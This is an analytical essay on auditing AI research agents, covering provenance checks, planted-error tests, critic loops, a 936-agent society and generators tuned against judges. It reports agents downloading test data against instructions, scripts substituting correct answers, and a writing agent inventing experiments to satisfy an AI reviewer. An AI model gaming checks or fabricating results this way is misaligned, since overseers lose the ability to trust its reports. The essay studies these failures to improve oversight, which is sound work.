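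An auditor that starts from a finished proposal has to reconstruct where each claim came from, unless the system that wrote the proposal recorded its sources along the way. *ResearchStudio-Idea* describes one system that does this, IdeaSpark. Its searches follow a fixed sequence, and the model can't use its own memory in place of them. The software prevents the model from looking for a research gap until the search results and the available full texts are saved.

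IdeaSpark also arranges earlier methods in a family tree. If the search missed one, the model may add it from memory, but the software marks it as non-citable. The remembered method can count against a new idea by showing that somebody already did it, but it can't be used as evidence that the idea is new. This restriction is sensible because the model's memory is unreliable.

Another check stops the run if the model invents a citation to IdeaSpark's own library of 31 research tactics, which the designers drew from accepted and rejected conference papers. The check does not verify references to the scientific literature.

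When the model could only guess at a detail, it records an "open author decision". One published proposal for training models to reason over long documents divides each answer into phases, with a note that the reader must decide what marks the boundary between them. Without such a note, a reader could easily think the method was complete.

IdeaSpark can also refuse to deliver a proposal, as it did in one run after proposing new mathematical guarantees for a sampling algorithm called Sticky Track-and-Stop. In its record of the refusal, IdeaSpark named a 2025 paper by Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, quoted the sentence in its abstract announcing the same guarantees, and explained why the proposal's one distinctive feature was only an internal step of the proof. It concluded that no edit could rescue the idea and listed three directions that the paper appears to leave open, each of which would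 need a new search. This was an easy case, since the topic the researchers supplied was almost exactly the paper's title. The record is still far more useful than a score, because someone who disagrees can open the paper and check the argument.

Similar checks can cover a whole study. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei et al., 2026) describes a system that goes from raw data to a finished paper. Before leaving the idea stage, the system must produce at least five candidate ideas and run at least three literature searches, including one on the chosen idea. It must also state what result would count against the hypothesis, what the searches found for and against the hypothesis's novelty, and what the data cannot establish. If anything is missing, the software sends the proposal back with the reason. Later checks cover the experiment and the text of the paper.

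Li and colleagues counted every rejection at the idea and experiment stages in 36 runs, each on a different dataset:

| Stage | Reason for the rejection | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A required field was empty | 25 |
| Idea | The proposal used absolute novelty wording | 2 |
| Idea | There were fewer than five candidate ideas | 1 |
| Experiment | A statistically nonsignificant analysis appeared as a finding | 51 |
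| Experiment | The verdict or the key numbers were missing | 24 |
| Experiment | The main result was unset or out of place, or the list of weak results had an error | 9 |
| Experiment | A reported number did not appear in the program's output | 1 |
| Experiment | Other | 2 |

Only four of the 36 runs passed both stages without a rejection. At the idea stage, almost all the rejections were for blank entries. These are worth catching, because no reader of the finished paper would see that "what the data cannot establish" had been left blank. But the check can't assess the quality of the text that later fills the blank.

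The two rejections for novelty wording don't show that the model rarely overclaims, because the model is already instructed never to write "first" or "no prior work" and to say that an idea "appears under-explored" based on the search. The paper is also inconsistent about whether software rewrites a forbidden phrase automatically, as the main text says, or rejects it and leaves the model to rewrite it, as in the list of checks.

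The most common rejection is of analyses that find no significant effect. The system must usually remove these from the paper and keep them only in the run's log. Across the 36 runs, 67 analyses stayed only in the logs, while 265 reached the papers. Removing the nonsignificant analyses stops the system from presenting a weak result as a discovery, and the statistical corrections must still count the removed tests. But someone who reads only the paper won't learn that those analyses found nothing. A short list of the removed analyses at the end of each paper would fix this.

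### What programs and models each fail to catch

IdeaSpark and OmniScientist both combine fixed program checks with judgments by a language model. A program applies the same rule every time, regardless of how persuasive the text is. IdeaSpark, for example, compares the final proposal character by character with the first draft to make sure that nobody has weakened the prediction that could refute it. But this check would also preserve a useless prediction, because it only detects changes to the text.

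| Part of the record | What a program can confirm | What requires judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage | The passage appears in the named paper | It supports the claim as worded |
| Search | The queries ran, and these papers came back | The queries covered other names for the idea |
| Number | The figure appears in the source or the program's output | It describes the same quantity in the same setting |
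| Planned test | A prediction is present and unchanged | Rival explanations predict something else |

The Sticky Track-and-Stop proposal shows why judgment is necessary. It passed IdeaSpark's citation check because the research tactics it cited were real. Detecting that it claimed the same result as the retrieved paper required a model to compare the two.

Model judgments can change from one run to the next, and a model prone to the same errors as the generator may approve them. Errors can also arise earlier, when a model splits the hypothesis into claims. If it leaves out an unstated premise, KnowHD never searches for evidence on that premise, and the groundedness score may even rise.

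Limiting the evidence can make an auditor's judgment easier. *Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery* gives its language model a fixed package of terms, source papers and uncertainty estimates, then uses an audit protocol to check the text the model writes. If a term occurs in only one or a few of the neighboring papers, the model must present it as a limited-source hypothesis or leave it out. According to the paper, this doesn't guarantee accuracy but makes unsupported statements easier to find, since an auditor can compare the text with a short list.

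### Measuring how easy a record is to check

A record is of little use if checking it takes as long as redoing the research. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures for reports written by AI research agents. It illustrates the measures with a constructed report on whether looking up documents makes a language model's long answers more accurate. The report makes three claims and doesn't mention two conflicts in its sources.

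| Measure | Calculation | Constructed report |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to a source / all claims | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim / all citations | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts in the evidence that the report discloses / all such conflicts | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim | Requires a trial with experts |

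A report that attached a real but irrelevant paper to every sentence would have high coverage and look well sourced, but its soundness would be zero. A new hypothesis can count as traceable even though no paper states it, because a recorded step of reasoning can link it to a source.

The averages can be high even when the most important claims are unsupported. If the constructed report added six uncontroversial statements with good sources, its coverage would rise from 33% to 78%, but the same two claims would still be unsupported. For a research proposal, it would make sense to report coverage separately for the central claims, such as the cause, the expected result and the novelty.

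Contradiction transparency is the hardest of the four to calculate because it requires knowing every conflict in the sources. An auditor that noticed and reported only one of two conflicts would score itself 100%. A fair measurement needs outside experts to list the conflicts, or a test in which researchers have planted them.

Audit effort is closest to what a reader cares about. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating it automatically by counting the steps and sources behind each claim, but a single dense proof could take longer to verify than ten short quotations. Effort also affects how much a system should show. IdeaSpark's designers first included the claims, objections and sources in the proposal itself, but found that they obscured the idea. The current version shows only the title, motivation and method, and keeps the rest in separate files. This is easier to read, but a busy reader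 may never open the files that list what is missing.

### Whether softer wording repairs an overclaim

Weaker wording can reduce the excess novelty that Du and colleagues measure. If a proposal claims novelty at level 3 on their scale and the evidence supports only level 1, rewriting the claim to level 1 removes the excess. But if an earlier paper already contains the idea and the evidence supports only level 0, the same rewrite leaves an excess of 1. Level 1 wording such as "appears under-explored" is then still false, and the proposal needs to credit the earlier paper.

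Replacing "first" with "appears under-explored based on this search" is an honest repair only if the record lists the databases, queries and closest papers, so that a reader can check the smaller claim. Without that list, a reader still comes away thinking the idea is new and has even less to check than before. Automatic replacement makes the same change in both cases because it doesn't examine the evidence, and it can also erase the sign that something was wrong. An auditor can preserve that sign by keeping the original sentence next to the revised one in the entry.

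Vagueness can make a claim safer without making it better supported. *ResearchStudio-Idea* compared proposals from four systems on 100 topics and had a judge search for earlier work that overlapped with each proposal. GPT-5.5, prompted without search tools, received the highest novelty score, 3.73 out of 5, compared with 2.92 for IdeaSpark. A separate judge ranked its proposals last for quality on every topic. According to the judges' explanations, GPT-5.5 kept producing nearly the same template, which was too vague to match any particular paper. In the invented example, changing "will halve" to "may reduce" is reasonable because a trial could still show no reduction, but changing it to "may influence citation behavior" would leave almost no result that could count against the claim.

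Disclosing gaps can also lower a proposal's ranking. In a small trial on five topics, IdeaSpark left its notes on open author decisions in the text that the quality judge read. The proposals dropped by about one place and fell behind those that the same underlying model wrote without IdeaSpark. Removing the notes restored their lead, and the main comparison left them out because no other system wrote any. Five topics are too few for a firm estimate. But if the effect is real, a developer who tunes a system to score well with such a judge will end up with one that doesn't disclose its gaps. To prevent this, the developer could score the idea with the notes removed and then check separately that the notes are complete.

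## Tests of whether an auditor stage helps

An auditor can find errors reliably without improving the final ideas, and it can improve the average idea while discarding good ones. Tests therefore need to measure separately whether the auditor finds known errors, whether the surviving ideas improve, and what is lost by adding the stage. Researchers have mostly studied these questions on different systems, and the first has the clearest answer.

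### Finding planted errors

The most direct test is to put errors into a document on purpose and count how many the auditor catches. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) did this with *DiscoveryAgent*, a system that analyzes data for scientists. It saves a trace of every step, including its queries, code, results and hypotheses. Separate audit agents can search the trace, so a scientist can ask one where a number in the report came from.

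DiscoveryAgent and two other AI systems had each built a program to classify stars whose brightness varies. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each system's final report and falsified 25 of them, repeating this with five different selections. They altered numbers, exaggerated effects, removed warnings or claimed validations that nobody had run. An auditor built on GPT-5.6 Sol then labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

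The score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged claims that were false) with recall (the share of false claims that the auditor flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The auditor scored 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's claims when it had the trace and 0.268 when it had only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would score 0.67, so the auditor probably flagged very few without the trace. It could also answer "uncertain", which is the right answer when an auditor has no evidence, but that answer earned no credit.

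The same auditor did worse on the other two systems' records, even though those contained the evidence. One report gave a coverage figure as 58.7% when the true value was 44.3%. Only three of six audits noticed, because the summary pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it. All three audits of another report missed that it had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to test it.

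Half of the claims in this test were false, which is far more than in most real reports. If precision and recall were both 0.965, the auditor would wrongly flag 3.5% of true claims. In a report where only 5% of the claims were false, about 41% of the auditor's flags would then be mistakes. The auditor would still save a reader a great deal of work, but the reader would need to check each flagged claim before treating it as false.

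Queen and colleagues also tested whether the audit agents help people. They planted 36 errors in an AI-written paper and gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to find mistakes.

| | Paper and code only | With audit agents and the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 4 | 4 |
| Mistakes reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

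The first group found one planted error between them. The second group did much better but still missed about 90% of the errors. The first group had no trace and could not use any AI tools, so the comparison can't show whether these audit agents are better than an ordinary coding assistant. Four people per group are also too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

The audit agents also found errors that nobody had planted. One traced a suspiciously convenient set of predictions to test data that the system had downloaded against instructions, and identified the round in which it happened. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint and reran the work with tighter controls. In a genetics project, an audit showed that the system had treated all genes whose names start with "CD" as related copies of each other, which undermined that round's conclusion.

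None of the eight types of planted error was a false claim of novelty, and the auditor in the main test had no internet access. The results are good evidence that an auditor can compare a report with the system's own records, but they don't show whether it can find prior work that the report omits.

### Three gates and twelve problems

Finding errors is only useful if it leads to better ideas. *NOVA-Test* describes a procedure that rejects a hypothesis unless it passes three gates:

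1. **Structural analogy.** The hypothesis borrows a solution from another field, and the gate checks whether the parts of the two problems correspond. The invented hypothesis about longer and longer training texts might borrow from the way children learn to read. The analogy would fail if models invent citations for reasons unrelated to text length.
2. **Nearest prior work.** The gate compares the hypothesis with the closest earlier work.
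3. **Falsifiability.** The hypothesis needs an explicit plan for a test that could prove it wrong.

The test covered 12 problems in machine learning and computer science. It compared NOVA-Test's hypotheses with those from a single prompt and those from a literature search.

| Average judged score | NOVA-Test | Single prompt | Literature search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.88 | 3.00 | 2.83 |
| Technical specificity | 4.54 | 3.21 | 3.00 |
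| Falsifiability | 4.79 | 4.46 | 4.21 |

A separate audit against 488 earlier works labeled ten of NOVA-Test's 12 hypotheses "plausibly novel", compared with three of the 12 from the literature search. The abstract does not specify whether people or a language model assigned these labels. This matters because a model's judgment of novelty can change with the wording of the prompt.

The difference is large but rests on 24 hypotheses, 12 in each group. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, running from about 52% to 98% for NOVA-Test and from 5% to 57% for the literature search. The published one-sided *p*-value is 0.006. It would rise to 0.05 if a second person relabeled one hypothesis in each group to NOVA-Test's disadvantage. Reliably detecting a smaller improvement, from 50% to 70% plausibly novel, would take about 93 hypotheses per group.

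Even a larger sample would leave the cause of the gain unclear. NOVA-Test generates ideas by analogy as well as checking them, so the gain might come from the generator rather than the gates. Separating the two would require comparing hypotheses from the same pool that pass the gates with those that don't. The final audit also measures nearly the same thing as the second gate, which gives NOVA-Test an advantage that might not carry over to other measures of quality.

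### Selection when the truth is known

A cleaner test needs hypotheses that can be checked without a judge. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* gets these from two benchmarks whose results are already in tables. NAS-Bench-201 lists the accuracy of every possible version of a small neural network on three image collections, and HPOBench covers 30,000 combinations of training settings.

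Each hypothesis predicts that a change will help more, or less, when some other feature is present. A program looks up whether the prediction is correct. Of the 1,740 possible claims of this kind on NAS-Bench-201, 198 are true, so a random guess would be right 11% of the time. The researchers registered their main tests in advance so they could not choose an analysis after seeing the results.

In the most successful setup, Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted 30 claims and then chose ten of them in a separate call. The instructions told it to keep claims that it considered at least 55% likely but that it expected other models to doubt. The researchers measured the outcome with a score they call excess truth:

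*R* = Σ (*T* − π)

*T* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the probability that a panel of other models gave the claim, adjusted to fit how often such claims are true. A true claim that the panel put at 30% adds 0.7, while a false claim that it put at 90% subtracts 0.9. Each row below averages 24 runs:

| How Sonnet arrived at ten claims | Share that were true | Excess truth per run |
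|---|---|---|
| Wrote ten directly | 79% | 1.10 |
| Drafted 30 and kept the ten most likely to be true | 82% | 0.91 |
| Drafted 30 and kept those it believed but expected others to doubt | 83% | 2.87 |

Random selection from the same drafts would have averaged 1.32, so most of the gain came from selection rather than from writing more claims. The program checked the selected drafts against a table, so selection could not inflate this result the way it inflates a judge's scores.

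The gain depends heavily on a few recurring claims. When the researchers removed the ten that contributed most, the advantage over the original direct runs almost disappeared. They confirmed the result for only one model on one benchmark. It is also unclear why the step works, because when Sonnet was asked about the claims separately, it rated only 27% of those it had kept as at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of those it had dropped.

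The second call also read no papers and ran no experiments, so it was a selection step, not an audit. Its results show that a second pass can improve a set of hypotheses, but not whether evidence from the literature would improve the set further. Xiong and colleagues came closer to testing that in an earlier biomedical study, where choosing the best-supported of five hypotheses raised accuracy by a few points.

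### What selection and critique lose

A step that keeps ten claims out of 30 will discard good ones. In the Sonnet experiment, 78% of the discarded claims in one category and 64% in another were true. The loss is small if the system can write 30 more claims for a few cents, but serious if the discarded idea was the one a laboratory needed. Few tests measure how often an auditor discards good ideas. ClaimNov does, through its false-alarm rate, but it doesn't estimate what the rejected ideas were worth.

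A critic that prompts a rewrite may replace a good hypothesis with a worse one, and this loss is less visible than a rejection by an auditor, which leaves a record of the hypothesis. Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, studied how much critique changes the hypotheses in a system that explains unexpected findings in biology. Each explanation is a chain of causes that starts from a molecular event. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes explanations and another criticizes them.

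The same prompt can produce different answers each time, so a change after critique may not be caused by the critique. To separate the effect of critique from this variation, Byun and colleagues started every run on a given finding from the same five hypotheses. They used four findings and did 15 runs on each: five with no critique, five with one round and five with up to five rounds, for 60 runs in all. A judge decided whether matching hypotheses from two runs described the same mechanism.

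extra change = difference between runs with different numbers of rounds − average difference between reruns with the same number

The first two columns below follow from the published averages:

| Comparison | Hypotheses that differed | Expected from reruns alone | Extra change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique and one round | 68% | 33.5% | 34.5 |
| One round and five rounds | 68% | 66% | 1.3 |
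| No critique and five rounds | 73% | 33% | 39.8 |

Two thirds of the hypotheses differed between one round and five, but two runs with the same number of rounds differed almost as much. Without the reruns, a reader would attribute the whole difference to the four extra rounds. Nearly all the measurable effect came from the first round, and the pattern was the same when two other models, including GPT-5.5, were the judges.

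Critique also made the results much less repeatable. Without it, reruns always produced the same mechanisms, but with one round of critique, 58% to 76% of matching hypotheses differed between reruns. This might mean that each hypothesis had several good repairs, or that the rewriting was partly arbitrary. The proposer conceded 61% of the critic's 332 demands, but nobody checked whether the critic was right.

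The experiment measures change, not improvement, because nobody knows the true mechanisms. The amount of change measured also depends on the judge's criteria for a difference. When the researchers replaced the first cause in a chain, the judge detected the change in 83% of cases with the full instructions and 38% with minimal ones. It detected only 13% of replacements in the middle of a chain, so the experiment probably missed many smaller revisions. Developers could still compare five rounds with one before paying for five.

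### A critic that cannot change the answer

An auditor can also have no effect because of how the designers connected it to the rest of the system. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for answering legal questions. One agent drafts an answer with citations. A second agent, the critic, checks each claim against the passage it cites and labels it supported, partly supported, unsupported or wrongly cited. The critic sees the question, the passages and the draft, but not the drafter's reasoning.

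The software then releases the answer if a simple program finds the required sections and citations, regardless of the critic's verdict. In 98.6% of runs, the first draft passed this format check and went out unchanged. The drafter receives the critic's instructions only if the check fails, and no failing draft later passed.

In one published example, the question was whether a marketing agreement addresses ownership of intellectual property. The draft answer was no, citing a clause about revenue sharing. The critic marked this claim as unsupported, but the answer went out anyway. The answer, like a claim of novelty, is a claim of absence, which no single passage can establish.

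Qian and colleagues deliberately did not let the critic decide which answers to accept, because results were worse when it did. When the system accepted only drafts with a critic score of at least 0.95, it rewrote almost every answer, and the rewrites lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 48.1%. The critic's scores were not precise enough for that threshold.

GANDR was 11.3 points more accurate than the best alternative, but Qian and colleagues attribute none of this to the audit. Their accuracy measure couldn't have detected much benefit from the audit, since it checks whether each citation leads to a real passage, not whether the passage supports the claim. The critic did produce a useful record. Measured against labels that two people trained in law gave to 148 claims, it flagged poorly supported ones with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.88.

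These results don't test a middle course, in which the system keeps the draft and deletes or rewords only the claims that the critic flags, instead of rewriting the whole answer. For a research proposal, that would mean removing "no one has tried this" and leaving the experiment unchanged. A simpler precaution for any auditor is to reverse its verdicts in a trial run and see whether the output changes. If the output stays the same, the auditor isn't controlling quality, though its verdicts may still be a good record.

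### Checking in a society of 936 agents

The largest study of AI agents checking each other's work is *A Society of AI Scientists*. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, dates the preprint to November 19, 2026 and credits it to Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed each other's papers. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

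In a journal that the agents had founded, agents that read only the text were poor referees. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, but the referees could not tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one. An auditor that made the same mistake would penalize research proposals for disclosing their gaps.

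Agents that examined or ran the code did much better. When the referees were unavailable, the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting papers and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent then checked its own submission, discovered that the benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

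Running the code also showed which objections were right. An agent turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and tested them on the papers' data:

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the paper's main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The referees' "major" and "minor" labels only partly predicted whether a criticism overturned the main result. Half of the major criticisms did, compared with a fifth of the minor ones.

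Checks were weakest on interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a nonsignificant result as proof of no effect. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a similar finding from student projects, where reviewing agents reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

New ideas were also scarce. The preprint compared 125 agent studies on continual learning (how models learn new tasks without forgetting old ones) with 166 human papers on the subject. According to Maier, 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 20% of the agent studies. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favor such contributions. In a broader comparison of 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months,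 two AI judges rated the human work only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale.

The society had no control group without review, so it can't show whether checking improved the research or discouraged new ideas. It does suggest why auditing a proposal is harder than auditing a finished study. A hypothesis usually has no code or data, so an auditor can't use the agents' most reliable method. That leaves the search record, the quoted sources and the reasoning to check, and checking the reasoning requires the kind of interpretation the agents did worst at.

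### Auditors from the generator's own family

If the same model writes and audits a hypothesis, it may miss an error twice for the same reason. Suppose an auditor misses a share *m* of ordinary errors. Suppose also that a share *s* of the generator's errors come from blind spots that both models have, and that the auditor misses all of these. Its overall miss rate is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*

When *m* is 20%, the auditor misses 20% of the errors if there are no shared blind spots, and 60% if half of the errors come from shared blind spots.

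A planted-error test mostly measures *m*. The generator did not make the planted errors, so they may not be the kind it tends to miss. An auditor could do very well on them and much worse on the generator's own errors. In the DiscoveryAgent test, Claude models wrote the false claims and GPT models audited them, so that test also can't show whether a Claude auditor would have done better or worse.

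Evidence of shared blind spots comes mainly from observation. Maier reports that agents in the society had them when they ran on the same model families. Torres summarizes a similar account by Yue Shen, whose team in a protein-design competition used separate agents to coordinate, execute and review the work. The reviewer helped, but the agents shared assumptions, so the reviewer's approval did not guarantee that the work was correct.

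Putting the critic in a separate conversation removes only part of the problem. GANDR's critic never sees the drafter's reasoning, so it can't be swayed by it, but both agents use the same underlying model. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system in which a different model criticizes the question and a reviewer from another model family reruns the study from its records. All five reported runs used this arrangement, so they don't show what a reviewer from the same family would have missed.

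Using another company's model as the auditor does not guarantee independence, because developers train their models on much of the same text and often in similar ways. Sinhahajari and colleagues tested two judges, one from Google and one from DeepSeek, and both favored research questions written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over the human authors' questions, contrary to the experts' preferences. Checks that don't rely on a model's opinion, such as rerunning code or looking up a quotation, are more reliably independent.

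A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether, and by how much, an auditor's independence from the generator reduces missed overclaims. Researchers would collect overclaims that a generator made by itself and have experts confirm them. They would then give these overclaims, with the same evidence, to auditors from the generator's model family and from other families, and compare the miss rates. None of the experiments on auditors described so far has made this comparison.

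### Generators tuned to pass the check

A fixed auditor can also become less useful over time if developers adjust the generator to pass it. Imagine 100 proposals, of which 50 overclaim. The auditor catches 90% of one kind of overclaim, such as the word "first", but only 10% of another, such as a vague claim that matches no single paper. Tuning the generator changes the mix without reducing the total:

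| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Easily caught overclaims | 40 | 10 |
| Rarely caught overclaims | 10 | 40 |
| Proposals rejected | 37 | 13 |
| Overclaims that pass | 13 | 37 |

Nearly three times as many overclaims would reach the reader, but the developer would see rejections fall by almost two thirds and might conclude that the generator was overclaiming less.

The tabulated-benchmark study observed something similar with a judge. An automatic optimizer repeatedly rewrote the instructions for generating claims and kept the versions that Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest for novelty and quality. The researchers then tested the final instructions in new runs:

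| Benchmark and generator | True claims, direct generation | True claims, tuned for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79% | 43% |
| NAS-Bench-201, Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 28% |
| NAS-Bench-201, GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 26% |
| HPOBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 82% | 43% |
| HPOBench, Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 42% |
| HPOBench, GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 35% |

The judge's scores rose while the share of true claims fell by between 46% and 68%. The optimizer had banned two kinds of claim because experts would find them obvious, and these were also the kinds most likely to be true. That explains part of the drop, but on HPOBench the tuned claims were also much less accurate than direct claims of the same kind.

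Using a judge from another model family only partly exposed the problem. In all six comparisons, GPT-6 Astra rated the tuned claims as more novel than the direct ones but lower in quality. Its combined score still rose slightly or stayed the same, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the loss of truth.

This was one set of instructions from one optimizer run, and the judge gave opinions without checking evidence. An auditor that requires a quotation from a real source should be harder to fool, although a generator could still learn to avoid claims specific enough to check. Miyai and colleagues saw how a system can start to game its reviewer when their writing agent invented experiments that an AI reviewer had said were missing. Nobody has yet reported tuning a generator against an evidence-checking auditor and then having experts count the remaining overclaims.

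The tabulated-benchmark study recommends reporting the share of claims that are true in a checkable subset alongside any judge's score. For novelty, a developer could set aside proposals whose closest precedents experts have already found and never use them for tuning. If the generator's pass rate rose while the auditor caught a smaller share of the overclaims in new, expert-checked proposals, the generator would have learned to get overclaims past the auditor.
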